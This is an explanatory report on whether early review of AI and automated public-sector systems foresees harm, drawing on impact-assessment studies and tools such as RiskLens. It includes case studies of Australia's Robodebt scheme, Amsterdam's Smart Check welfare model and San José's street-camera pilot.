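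The concerns students added depended on which form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, which mentions stereotyping, added it to their top concerns, and nobody who had used another form did. Several students who had used the US form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about children. Evidently, mentioning a harm on a form can be enough to make someone list it. But each student could name only three issues, so a new concern probably replaced an old one. Because the products didn't exist, nobody can say whether the new concern mattered more.

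No group discussed the products without a form, so some of the change may have come from talking about them for an hour. Johnson and Heidari also ran no significance tests. The students' complaints may be more informative than their scores. Several said they didn't know enough about the product to answer the questions, and one thought Microsoft's form was for "more fleshed out products rather than just ideas". Another said the team had to make a lot of assumptions. Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot often found that parts of the form didn't apply.

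People also miss harms in products they know well, so lack of information isn't the only reason harms go unforeseen. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes a trial by Open Loop, a program that Facebook started and supports. Ten AI companies, most of them European, took part in late 2020, though two stayed only for the first week. Each did a simplified assessment of one of its existing products under a draft law written for the trial. In the fourth week, the companies received a "playbook" with step-by-step instructions, a list of values, and examples of harms and safeguards.

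All the companies identified some risks from the draft law alone, but these were mostly technical, such as biased data or poor performance. The playbook led them to consider a wider range of risks. RiAtlas, an Italian company that monitors patients' health, realized that insurers might use its results to set the terms of people's policies. Rogervoice, whose software turns speech into text so that deaf people can make phone calls, saw that the software might work less well for some accents and age groups. After reading the playbook, all the participants said they would change their assessments.

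As in the classroom, there was no comparison group, and the companies did not have to make the changes they described. Facebook also had a stake in the conclusions, one of which was that lawmakers should require companies to follow a risk-assessment procedure rather than decide in advance which sectors count as high-risk.

Still, the trial fits an argument in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), a workshop paper that quotes Collingridge's dilemma. The paper suggests that people often fail to anticipate harm because of "failures of imagination". A good list of examples can help reviewers imagine harms, but they can't learn from it how often an unbuilt tool will make mistakes.

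### Deciding which harms matter

The companies in the Open Loop trial were less successful at ranking risks. Most did not rate how serious their risks were, perhaps because the draft law didn't explicitly require it. Before they saw the playbook, 60% had estimated how likely a harm was, and 40% had considered the consequences of their own safeguards. Every figure in that survey is a multiple of 20%, so probably only five companies answered. Several were unsure how to judge whether a safeguard would work. For example, the maker of a face-swapping app could add watermarks to discourage misleading videos, but would struggle to measure the watermarks' effect even after release.

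A much larger set of assessments shows similar difficulties. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight of its staff. The assessments covered systems that recommend music and podcasts or manage subscriptions, and some of these systems did not use AI. Product teams answered more than two dozen questions with help from a specially trained colleague, including what the realistic worst cases were and how unequal the impact would have to be for the team to act.

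The teams could list many possible harms. A system might favour popular musicians so strongly that new ones can't earn a living, cancel a genuine customer's subscription by mistake, or give poor recommendations in countries where it has little data. But teams often had no baseline to compare their results with and no threshold for acting on them. If recommendations are slightly worse in one country and a fraud filter wrongly blocks one customer in a thousand, a team without an agreed measure can't say which problem to fix first, or whether either is bad enough to fix.

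Some teams had inherited old systems they didn't fully understand. Others depended on data from another team's system and could not see the whole chain. Many lacked the time or engineers to run the tests they thought necessary. These teams worked on real products, often with users, so a reviewer with only a proposal would presumably find ranking even harder.

Ashar and colleagues report that the process helped teams use less data, add safety mechanisms and improve search and recommendations. However, the researchers had helped conduct the assessments, and they did not compare these teams with similar teams that had no assessment. They were studying the difficulties of doing assessments, so they did not test whether the harms on the teams' lists later occurred.

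One way to check experts' priorities is to compare what they warn about with what goes wrong. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, did this with model cards, the information sheets that developers publish alongside AI models. They collected about 460,000 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The researchers sorted the 37,401 risks in the remaining cards into categories and did the same with 869 recorded incidents:

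| Kind of harm | Share of developers' warnings | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers focused mostly on problems they could find by testing a model, and gave little attention to how a fraudster might use it. Academic researchers also gave malicious use and misinformation less weight than the incidents would suggest. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks in their frameworks, and misinformation 6%. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of their risks but only 4% of the incidents.

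That doesn't prove the researchers wrong, because the incidents come from news reports, and a slow loss of decent jobs is less likely to make the news than a deepfake scam. The comparison also doesn't show whether any individual developer was right, because Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues compared totals and did not track what happened with each model. The developers' totals could match the incident percentages exactly even if every developer were wrong about their own models.

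### Software that suggests harms

If people overlook harms because they fail to imagine them, software might help by suggesting some. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two earlier tools of this kind. AHA!, from 2023, uses a language model to write examples of how a planned use of AI might harm different groups of people. Farsight, from 2024, is for developers writing the instructions for an AI application. It finds reports of past incidents that resemble those instructions and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

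Their own tool, RiskLens, matches a new product to past incidents more systematically. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of the product and fills in eight features, including the type of technology, the field it is used in, the scale and the intended users. Every incident in the database has the same eight features. The software then gives each incident a relevance score between 0 and 1:

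score = σ(*β*₁*m*₁ + … + *β*₈*m*₈ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar the two descriptions are. The *β*s are weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Technology type has the largest weight of the eight features, at 1.178. If an incident would otherwise score 0.50, a match on technology type raises its score to about 0.76.

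RiskLens shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents. It then uses a language model to explain why each might be relevant, write a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product, and suggest safeguards. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, for example, RiskLens picked a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The two products are in different fields, but both hold information that people want to keep private. A simpler method that compares only the wording picked a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's picture generator.

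To set the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. They then tested RiskLens against the simpler method on 50 other products, again with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o picked RiskLens's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%.

RiskLens's weights came from products and incidents collected up to October 2024. A further test used 150 products collected between November 2024 and June 2026, and GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choice for 128 of them (85%). This shows that the matching still works on newer products, by GPT-4o's standards, but not that RiskLens can predict harm, because nobody checked whether any of the 150 products later harmed anyone. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings behind RiskLens's weights, so the test partly measured how well RiskLens had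 learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments.

Tang and colleagues also tested the tool, RiskLens, on 21 people with some experience of AI, including graduate students and researchers. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, used RiskLens, and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant said that the incident reports made a decision "feel more defensible", which is good only if the decision was right. The study had no control group, so participants might have rated a second attempt just as highly without the software. No independent expert rated the plans either.

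Such a tool could still help a benefits office. Someone proposing an automated check for benefit fraud might read about Michigan's false accusations before starting the assessment. But a database of past incidents is least useful for foreseeing new kinds of harm, and it contains little information about how many similar systems have worked without trouble.

### Waiting for evidence instead of guessing

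Another approach is to rely less on foresight. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that an organization judge a use case together with its *scope*, meaning how much the system may do on its own, how closely people check it, how many cases it handles and whom it affects. The organization first decides what scope is acceptable for a pilot, then whether the pilot is worth its cost, and later whether to expand the system. Evidence collected at one scope doesn't automatically count at another. For example, if staff approved every decision during the pilot, the results can't justify letting the system act alone.

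In an invented example, a company uses AI to handle refunds. One case in a hundred is an improper attempt that would cost $200 if it got through, and the company will accept losses of $300,000 a year. A pilot with 300 cases a day would lose at most $219,000 a year, so it needs no safeguard to stay under the limit. At the planned volume of 1,644 cases a day, the loss would be about $1.2 million, so safeguards would have to stop 75% of the improper attempts. The company's reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the improper attempts among them, which is only 31% of the total (0.85 × 600 ÷ 1,644). The full system would therefore exceed the limit even if the pilot went perfectly.

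The reviewers' 85% also counts only if someone has tested it. The company could plant improper cases among the real ones and see how many the reviewers catch. If it plants 59 and they catch them all, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such cases. For each safeguard, the framework uses the lower of the rate in the plan and the rate the test supports. If a required test is missing, the result is "insufficient" and the company has to extend the pilot before expanding, unless another part of the risk check has already failed. A proposal that leaves out essential information is not approved until someone supplies it.

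An earlier version of Srivastava's software shows why this rule matters. It approved one expansion because the plan assumed that an untested safeguard would catch every improper attempt. It approved another based on the plan's optimistic figure, even though reviewers had caught none of 59 planted cases. If missing evidence can count as a pass, a team is better off skipping a test it might fail.

Srivastava also tried the first step on the US government's 2025 inventory of AI uses, which has 3,611 entries. Of these, 152 were pilots or not yet deployed. The software sorted a sample of 12 entries and cleared none for a live pilot. It limited nine to simulation and put three on hold, including a chatbot for the Small Business Administration's website. The agencies' claims about benefits counted only as hypotheses. An inventory entry contains little evidence, so these results reflect the records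 more than the dangers of the 12 tools. Srivastava did not track how the tools turned out.

The framework has not been tested in a real organization. Its detailed examples are synthetic, and its thresholds are provisional. Applying it to every proposal would delay many harmless systems, because almost every proposal lacks evidence. The framework also still depends on foresight, because it can only test for harms that someone has thought of. In the refund example, someone had to think of improper refunds, estimate how common they were and put a price on each one, and the software uses those estimates without checking them.

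### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The nearest thing to a test of prediction comes from company filings. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about significant risks to their business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched these filings to AI incidents involving the same companies. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, 45% involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed before the incident.

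The figure varied a great deal with the kind of harm. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved in an incident where its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved in changes to its search engine that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

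These filings are a poor substitute for reviews of proposals. A company may foresee a harm but leave it out because it won't cost investors anything. The disclosures also concern a company's AI in general and are often made after its products are on sale. And Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents, so warnings that never came true didn't count against a company. By this measure, a company that disclosed all 24 types of risk in their scheme would have a perfect record.

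They also cite a discouraging precedent from cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the disclosures were somewhat informative. This link weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it. Something similar could happen to AI assessments if reviewers get into trouble for leaving out a harm but not for listing one that never happens.

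A proper test would ask each reviewer, before an office commits money to a tool, to write down the probability of specific harms within a year of launch. Each harm would be described in terms that someone else could check, such as "claimants with poor English will wait at least a week longer than others". A year after launch, people who hadn't seen the forecasts would measure what happened.

Researchers could then grade the forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure. For each forecast, they subtract the outcome (1 if the harm occurred, 0 if not) from the probability and square the result. A lower average is better. If one tool in ten causes the harm, a reviewer who always says 10% will average 0.09 without reading any proposals. A reviewer who says 50% for the harmful tools and 5% for the others will average about 0.03. If experienced reviewers could not beat 0.09, their forecasts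 would be a poor basis for refusing proposals. Researchers could also use the same data to work out how many harmful tools reviewers catch and how often they raise false alarms, the two figures missing from the earlier calculation of when a review is worth doing.

The main difficulty in testing reviewers' forecasts is that acting on a correct warning can make it look wrong. If the office redesigns a tool because of a forecast, the harm may never occur, and if it refuses the tool, there will be no outcome to measure. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the forecasts sealed while the office makes its decision in the usual way. They would need an exception for grave warnings, since it would be wrong to let people get hurt for the sake of the study. The study would also have to be large. If one in ten tools caused harm, a study of 200 would include only about 20 harmful ones.

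No known study scores reviewers' forecasts about AI proposals in this way. An organization that already reviews proposals before funding them, as Stanford University does with some research, could start by adding a line for probabilities to its form. Measuring the outcomes would take more work, because many organizations don't keep the necessary records and a manager whose tool is running smoothly has little reason to look for people it has harmed.

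## Three projects in which early warnings were given

Nobody has scored reviewers' forecasts about AI proposals, but inquiries and journalists have reconstructed a few projects in enough detail to show who foresaw a problem and what happened after they objected. Three of these are an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, a model for checking benefit applications in Amsterdam, and a camera car in San José. The Australian scheme used a simple automated rule, not AI, but a benefits office could make the same mistakes with an AI system.

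### Robodebt: a legal warning left out of the Cabinet paper

People on Australian income support report their earnings every fortnight because the law sets their benefit one fortnight at a time. The tax office, however, supplied only each person's annual earnings. The scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the person's reported earnings, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If the average was higher, the government presumed that the person had under-reported, asked for evidence to the contrary, and billed anyone who couldn't supply it.

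Suppose a shop worker earns $26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year. The worker truthfully reports no earnings in any of those 13 fortnights. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The worker is entitled to the full $500 and owes nothing. But averaging spreads the $26,000 over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit to $50. The system would calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bill the worker $5,850.

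Officials had averaged people's income for more than 30 years, but only as a last resort. Experienced staff first contacted employers and talked to the recipient, and apparently few people complained. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had enough of these staff to review about 30,000 high-risk cases a year. By October 2014 it had counted 866,857 uninvestigated mismatches from three tax years. Its compliance branch proposed to clear them by averaging first and leaving recipients to correct the result online.

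DHS needed the agreement of the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was in charge of welfare policy. Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014. One DSS official later told investigators that the idea had seemed laughable, and another said it was bad enough to make a person want to swear, but neither told DHS this.

On 7 November 2014, a DSS policy manager advised colleagues in writing that the method "does not accord with legislation". The manager added that some debts would be too high, and that the government couldn't defend them in a tribunal or court. Five days later, another DSS official told colleagues that they would take the idea "off the table" and let DHS know once the lawyers had confirmed the problem. The lawyers replied on 18 December that debts calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but nobody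 told DHS before Christmas.

Within DHS, a lawyer had also worried in July that the debt figures would be inaccurate, and suggested not quoting amounts to recipients. The director developing the scheme thought this would "defeat the purpose". In December, the department's own analysis found that averaging raised debts by 13% overall, but the errors could be much larger for people like the shop worker.

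The draft proposal that DHS staff wrote that month included a due diligence checklist, marked "yes" for having assessed the legal risk and "no" for needing new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about it. In January 2015 staff sent the department's lawyers three questions but didn't ask whether averaging was lawful, so the answer didn't cover it.

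The compliance staff may have believed that the law allowed averaging. A DHS summary from October cited a section of the Social Security Act in support, and treated the fortnightly rule as policy rather than law. The two departments read the same law differently, and an independent legal opinion could have settled the matter cheaply. The government obtained one from its Solicitor-General in September 2019.

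By mid-January 2015, the objection had reached senior officials in both departments. A DHS brief of 15 January stated that the scheme would need a change of policy and possibly of the law, and estimated that it would save $1.2 billion. The next day a DSS manager told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, that the department's lawyers considered the method contrary to the law. Wilson replied that she had been concerned and would raise it with her counterpart at DHS.

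In February, DHS sent a proposal to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister. A royal commission into the scheme found that the document recognised the need for new legislation, and that Morrison understood this. Morrison authorised the departments to develop the idea further. On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved it as part of one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget. The paper given to the committee did not mention averaging or the legal problem.

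It took a decade to establish why the paper left this out. In its March 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials while they were preparing the submission. It did not refer him for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. It cleared Morrison and three other people of corrupt conduct.

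A pilot began in April 2015, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and later budgets expanded the scheme. The pilot was a weak safeguard because the Cabinet committee had already approved the measure. A pilot also can't show whether a calculation is legal. It could have shown how often the averages were wrong, but only if staff had asked employers for the real fortnightly figures, which was the work the scheme was meant to avoid.

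Later checks also failed. After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It classed this as corrupt conduct too, but again considered the admissible evidence too weak for a prosecution. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, five years after the first written advice.

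By then, the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which also reports a $1.2 billion settlement. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, perhaps because it also counts people who received a demand but had not paid. In the preface to its report, the commission found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" (reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

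But averaging was inaccurate as well as unlawful. If Parliament had changed the law in 2015 to allow it, the shop worker would still have received a bill for $5,850, and no court would have cancelled it. The DSS policy advice covered both the law and the risk that some debts would be too high, while the lawyers' one-sentence answer covered only the law. A department whose early review consisted only of legal approval could have fixed the legal defect and still done most of the harm.

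Because DSS staff had put their warning in writing, the royal commission could show in 2023 what officials had known, although this came too late to help most of the people affected. The case supports Selbst's argument that assessments are worth having as records even when nobody acts on them.

### Smart Check: every assessment, and one refusal

Amsterdam's city government took far more care. It began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, just as a national scandal was emerging over parents whom the tax authorities had falsely accused of childcare benefit fraud. At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications looked doubtful enough to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model could lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.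 The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The City of Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but not their age, gender or nationality. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a human rights assessment and a security scan. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

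In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city on welfare. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age from the list. But after two more meetings, its members still objected to the idea itself. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

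A short calculation shows why that 3% matters. Anyone could have done it in 2021, before the city had a working model. Suppose the model catches 60% of fraudulent applications (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 90% of honest ones (its *specificity*). Out of 1,000 applications:

| | Applications | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Honest | 970 | 97 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 |

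Only 18 of the 115 flagged applicants, or about 16%, have committed fraud. The model classifies most applicants correctly, but there are so many honest ones that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the model would have to flag fewer than 2% of honest applicants.

This model would also flag 11.5% of applicants, while Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged about 7%, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It would therefore increase the number of investigations, which the project was meant to reduce.

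The city could reasonably have replied that Smart Check looked for applications with serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. If 15% of applications had such errors, 51% of the same model's flags would be correct. This calculation couldn't have settled whether to build the model, but to respond to it, the city would have had to say how common the errors were and how accurate the model would have to be. A reviewer could have required both figures before the project went ahead.

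The city carried on, and in May 2022 it ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

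Staff ran the same test on their human caseworkers and found the opposite bias from the model's. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. An academic adviser had warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn the investigators' biases. The concern was sensible, but the model had not simply copied the caseworkers, so even an informed early warning can be wrong about the details.

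The team then changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called *reweighting*. It gave less weight to cases in which non-Western applicants had made serious errors and more to cases in which they had done nothing wrong, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of both groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city hadn't tested for that.

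Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee equal treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women, and told officials that the idea was fundamentally bad whatever they did to the data. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it.

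The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the dates) and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that should be flagged. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than people of other nationalities.

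Someone could have spotted the cause of the extra flags on paper. More than half of the past cases used in training had deserved an investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a sample will tend to predict too many problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

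The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, a 22% gap would mean about 44 were women and 36 were men. A fair system could easily produce a gap of that size.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

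The city argues that the trial worked as intended. De Koning described the approach as scientific, meaning that the city would test whether the model worked and stop if it didn't. The city did stop, before it used the model on most applicants. Compared with Robodebt, the testing succeeded. People in the pilot still bore some risk because a flag could now lead to a real investigation, though an employee first checked whether one was justified.

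When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured, so the welfare office was still not fair. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". If the city had followed the Participation Council's advice in March 2022, it would have saved money and spared people the pilot, but it might never have tested its caseworkers for bias.

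### San José: a pilot that started before the residents' review

San José has a detailed procedure for reviewing AI purchases and leads a national network that shares a template for it. In July 2023, its council told staff to find out whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. That December, a city car began filming streets in the south of the city. Four companies used the footage to test software for detecting potholes, rubbish and, more controversially, vehicles with people living in them.

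The city wrote rules for the pilot beforehand. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* shows that the rules banned using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, and promised consultation before and after the trial. But they allowed the city to use the data for parking violations and abandoned vehicles, and let the police request stored footage. Someone living in a van could lose their home through parking enforcement even if the system never identified anyone.

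The city's digital privacy office also brought in researchers from Data & Society to run an impact assessment with residents. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that most of the residents worked for immigrant rights and that many feared the city would use the system to penalize people living in vehicles. They asked whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or help with housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about the high rents and long waits for shelter that were pushing people into vehicles.

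City leaders described the project's purpose differently. The chief information officer said the city wanted to know where to send outreach teams, according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps*. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where all the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". The council had recently agreed, at Mahan's urging, to develop bans on parking recreational vehicles near schools and to create new tow-away zones. The residents' suspicion was therefore reasonable, and they needed no technical knowledge to form it.

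The assessment was still under way in 2024 when *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. According to Young and Kneese, the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents, and it brought them to a large audience. Critics called the project dystopian, and the city then shifted its focus from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. The assessment may therefore have influenced the project's new focus, even if the article created the pressure to change it.

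Young and Kneese were involved in the assessment, so they had little reason to play down its influence. But the software's performance may also have mattered. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an accuracy of 97% for potholes but only 12.5% for lived-in vehicles. It gives both privacy and limited capacity as reasons for removing encampment detection. A city might well drop a feature with such low accuracy even if nobody had complained.

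It is also not entirely clear what the city dropped. Tent detection had mostly been planned for later. In September 2025, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the cameras' AI had learned to detect, although that may describe the first phase. The second-phase results reported in StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* cover potholes, dumping and other debris.

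The city consulted different people when the project's purpose changed. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit that supports the project, writes that the city held two webinars in February 2025 aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs. These groups were a sensible choice for a project about bike lanes, but they are less likely to notice if the city starts looking for lived-in vehicles again.

For people living in vehicles, the change to the camera project may have made little difference. The City of San José's *Oversized and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement* describes the city's plan, under a separate program, to inventory these vehicles citywide and set up temporary tow-away zones. In January 2026 the city added parking investigations of the lived-in vehicles found by that program, which could lead to towing. The residents who took part in the assessment had worried less about cameras than about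 towing and displacement, which the city could carry out without AI.

### Who could have stopped each project

In each case someone identified a serious problem, but the people who raised it could not stop the project:

| Project | Who objected, and when | Who could stop it | What stopped or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | DSS policy staff in November 2014 and DSS lawyers in December, before Cabinet approval in March 2015 | Ministers | Legal advice and a court ruling in 2019 |
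| Smart Check | Welfare recipients' council, about a year before the pilot | The city's head of social affairs | Poor pilot results in 2023 |
| San José cameras | Residents, after the pilot had begun | City leaders | Press coverage in 2024, and perhaps poor accuracy |

The policy staff had already predicted both Robodebt's legal problem and its excessive debts, so better foresight would not have helped much. They needed a way to get their advice to the Cabinet committee without relying on the officials who wanted the scheme. If the rules had required DSS's lawyers to sign the Cabinet paper, for instance, someone would have had to ask them about averaging. Such a rule might have prevented almost all of the harm, and the legal question had an answer that a court could check.

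It is less clear that Amsterdam's Participation Council should have had a veto. Its objection was partly about values, such as whether a city should score people who ask for help, and a pilot can't settle that question. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would have accepted Smart Check, however well it worked. If De Koning was right, the opposition showed a lot about what recipients wanted but little about whether this model would fail. An elected city council would have been a more natural body to decide the question of values, if officials had asked it before they built anything.

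In San José, the timing limited what residents could do, because the city was already testing the system they were commenting on and the early findings had not been published. City staff told Young and Kneese that an earlier or more public assessment could have dealt with some of the concerns in the article. In Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, the lab that ran the assessment concludes more broadly from its first three trials that findings have influence when there is outside pressure to act on them, such as news coverage or a legal duty.

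These three cases can't show how often early review works, because people investigated them after something had gone wrong or caused an outcry. Projects that went well despite an early objection attract less attention, and the successes of early review are even harder to find. If another city had dropped its own version of Smart Check when welfare recipients first complained, there would be no pilot data to analyse, and reporters probably wouldn't have investigated the project.

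## Whether early review stops or changes projects

Organizations rarely announce that they have turned down an AI proposal, so refusals are much harder to count than scandals. The best evidence comes from researchers who have collected cases of abandoned AI systems, and from a few organizations that publish their reviewers' decisions.

### When organizations drop AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, distinguish *non-development*, deciding not to build a proposed system, from *abandonment*, deciding to stop building or using one. They searched AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies with 2,109 entries in October 2025, for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" in the field describing how the organization responded. Of the 143 candidates they found, 91 were AI systems that organizations had actually dropped, 77 of them (85%) after deployment.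 About 5% ended as proposals and another 5% as pilots, the group where Amsterdam's Smart Check would belong.

These percentages describe the cases in the database more accurately than they describe when organizations drop AI projects. A system gets an entry when someone reports a harm or a controversy, and a proposal that managers refuse in its first month has no users to complain and nothing for a journalist to find. Suppose organizations refuse 50 proposals and withdraw ten systems after launch. If the database includes eight of the withdrawals but only one of the refusals, 89% of its cases will be systems dropped after launch, even though organizations dropped 83% of the projects at the proposal stage.

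Chappidi and Singh also recorded why each system ended, often with several reasons per case. Some counts in their text differ from those in their summary table:

| Reason | Database, text (91 cases) | Database, table (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from the public, users or staff | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 26 | 23 | 14 |
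| Lack of resources | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organizational dynamics, such as changing priorities | 3 | 10 | 9 |

The text reports 26 cases with development problems, 23 of which involved poor performance, and the table's figure of 23 may count only those. The gap between 3 and 10 for organizational dynamics is harder to explain. These differences don't affect the main result, that ethical concerns dominate the database, but neither 3 nor 10 is a reliable count of how often organizational dynamics end a project.

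The last column comes from a survey of 28 AI practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organizations had dropped and five that went ahead against the practitioner's better judgment. All three cases with ethical concerns were among the 12 dropped systems, so the share of dropped systems with such concerns is 25%, not the 18% calculated from all 17 cases. That is still far below the 89% in the database, probably because the database collects controversies while the survey covered ordinary projects. Twelve cases from volunteers are not enough to establish how common either kind is.

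At least nine of the 12 projects ended before deployment, four of them while the team was still defining the problem. Yet most respondents said there was no formal process for deciding whether to build. Their teams stopped for reasons such as bad data, cost or lack of time. An early review would therefore have got credit for stopping some projects that were going to end anyway. A warning did not stop one of the five projects that went ahead. A practitioner told the client that a tool for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted a product with AI in it.

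An organization's stated reason for withdrawing an AI system may not be its only reason. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation. When Stanford took it down, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running, according to Chappidi and Singh. US agencies that retired AI tools in 2026 mostly gave no reason.

An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), covered 40 algorithms that critics wanted stopped. Of these, 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. These figures don't show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. Most of the abandoned algorithms had already been deployed.

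Johnson and colleagues describe six phases that such campaigns go through, often more than once: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The public rarely stops a proposal because discovery comes first, and people can't object to a system they have never heard of. In Arkansas, people with disabilities learned of an algorithm only when it cut their hours of home care. One of them asked the state to turn it off, and the state did so after three years, a lot of press coverage and a court ruling.

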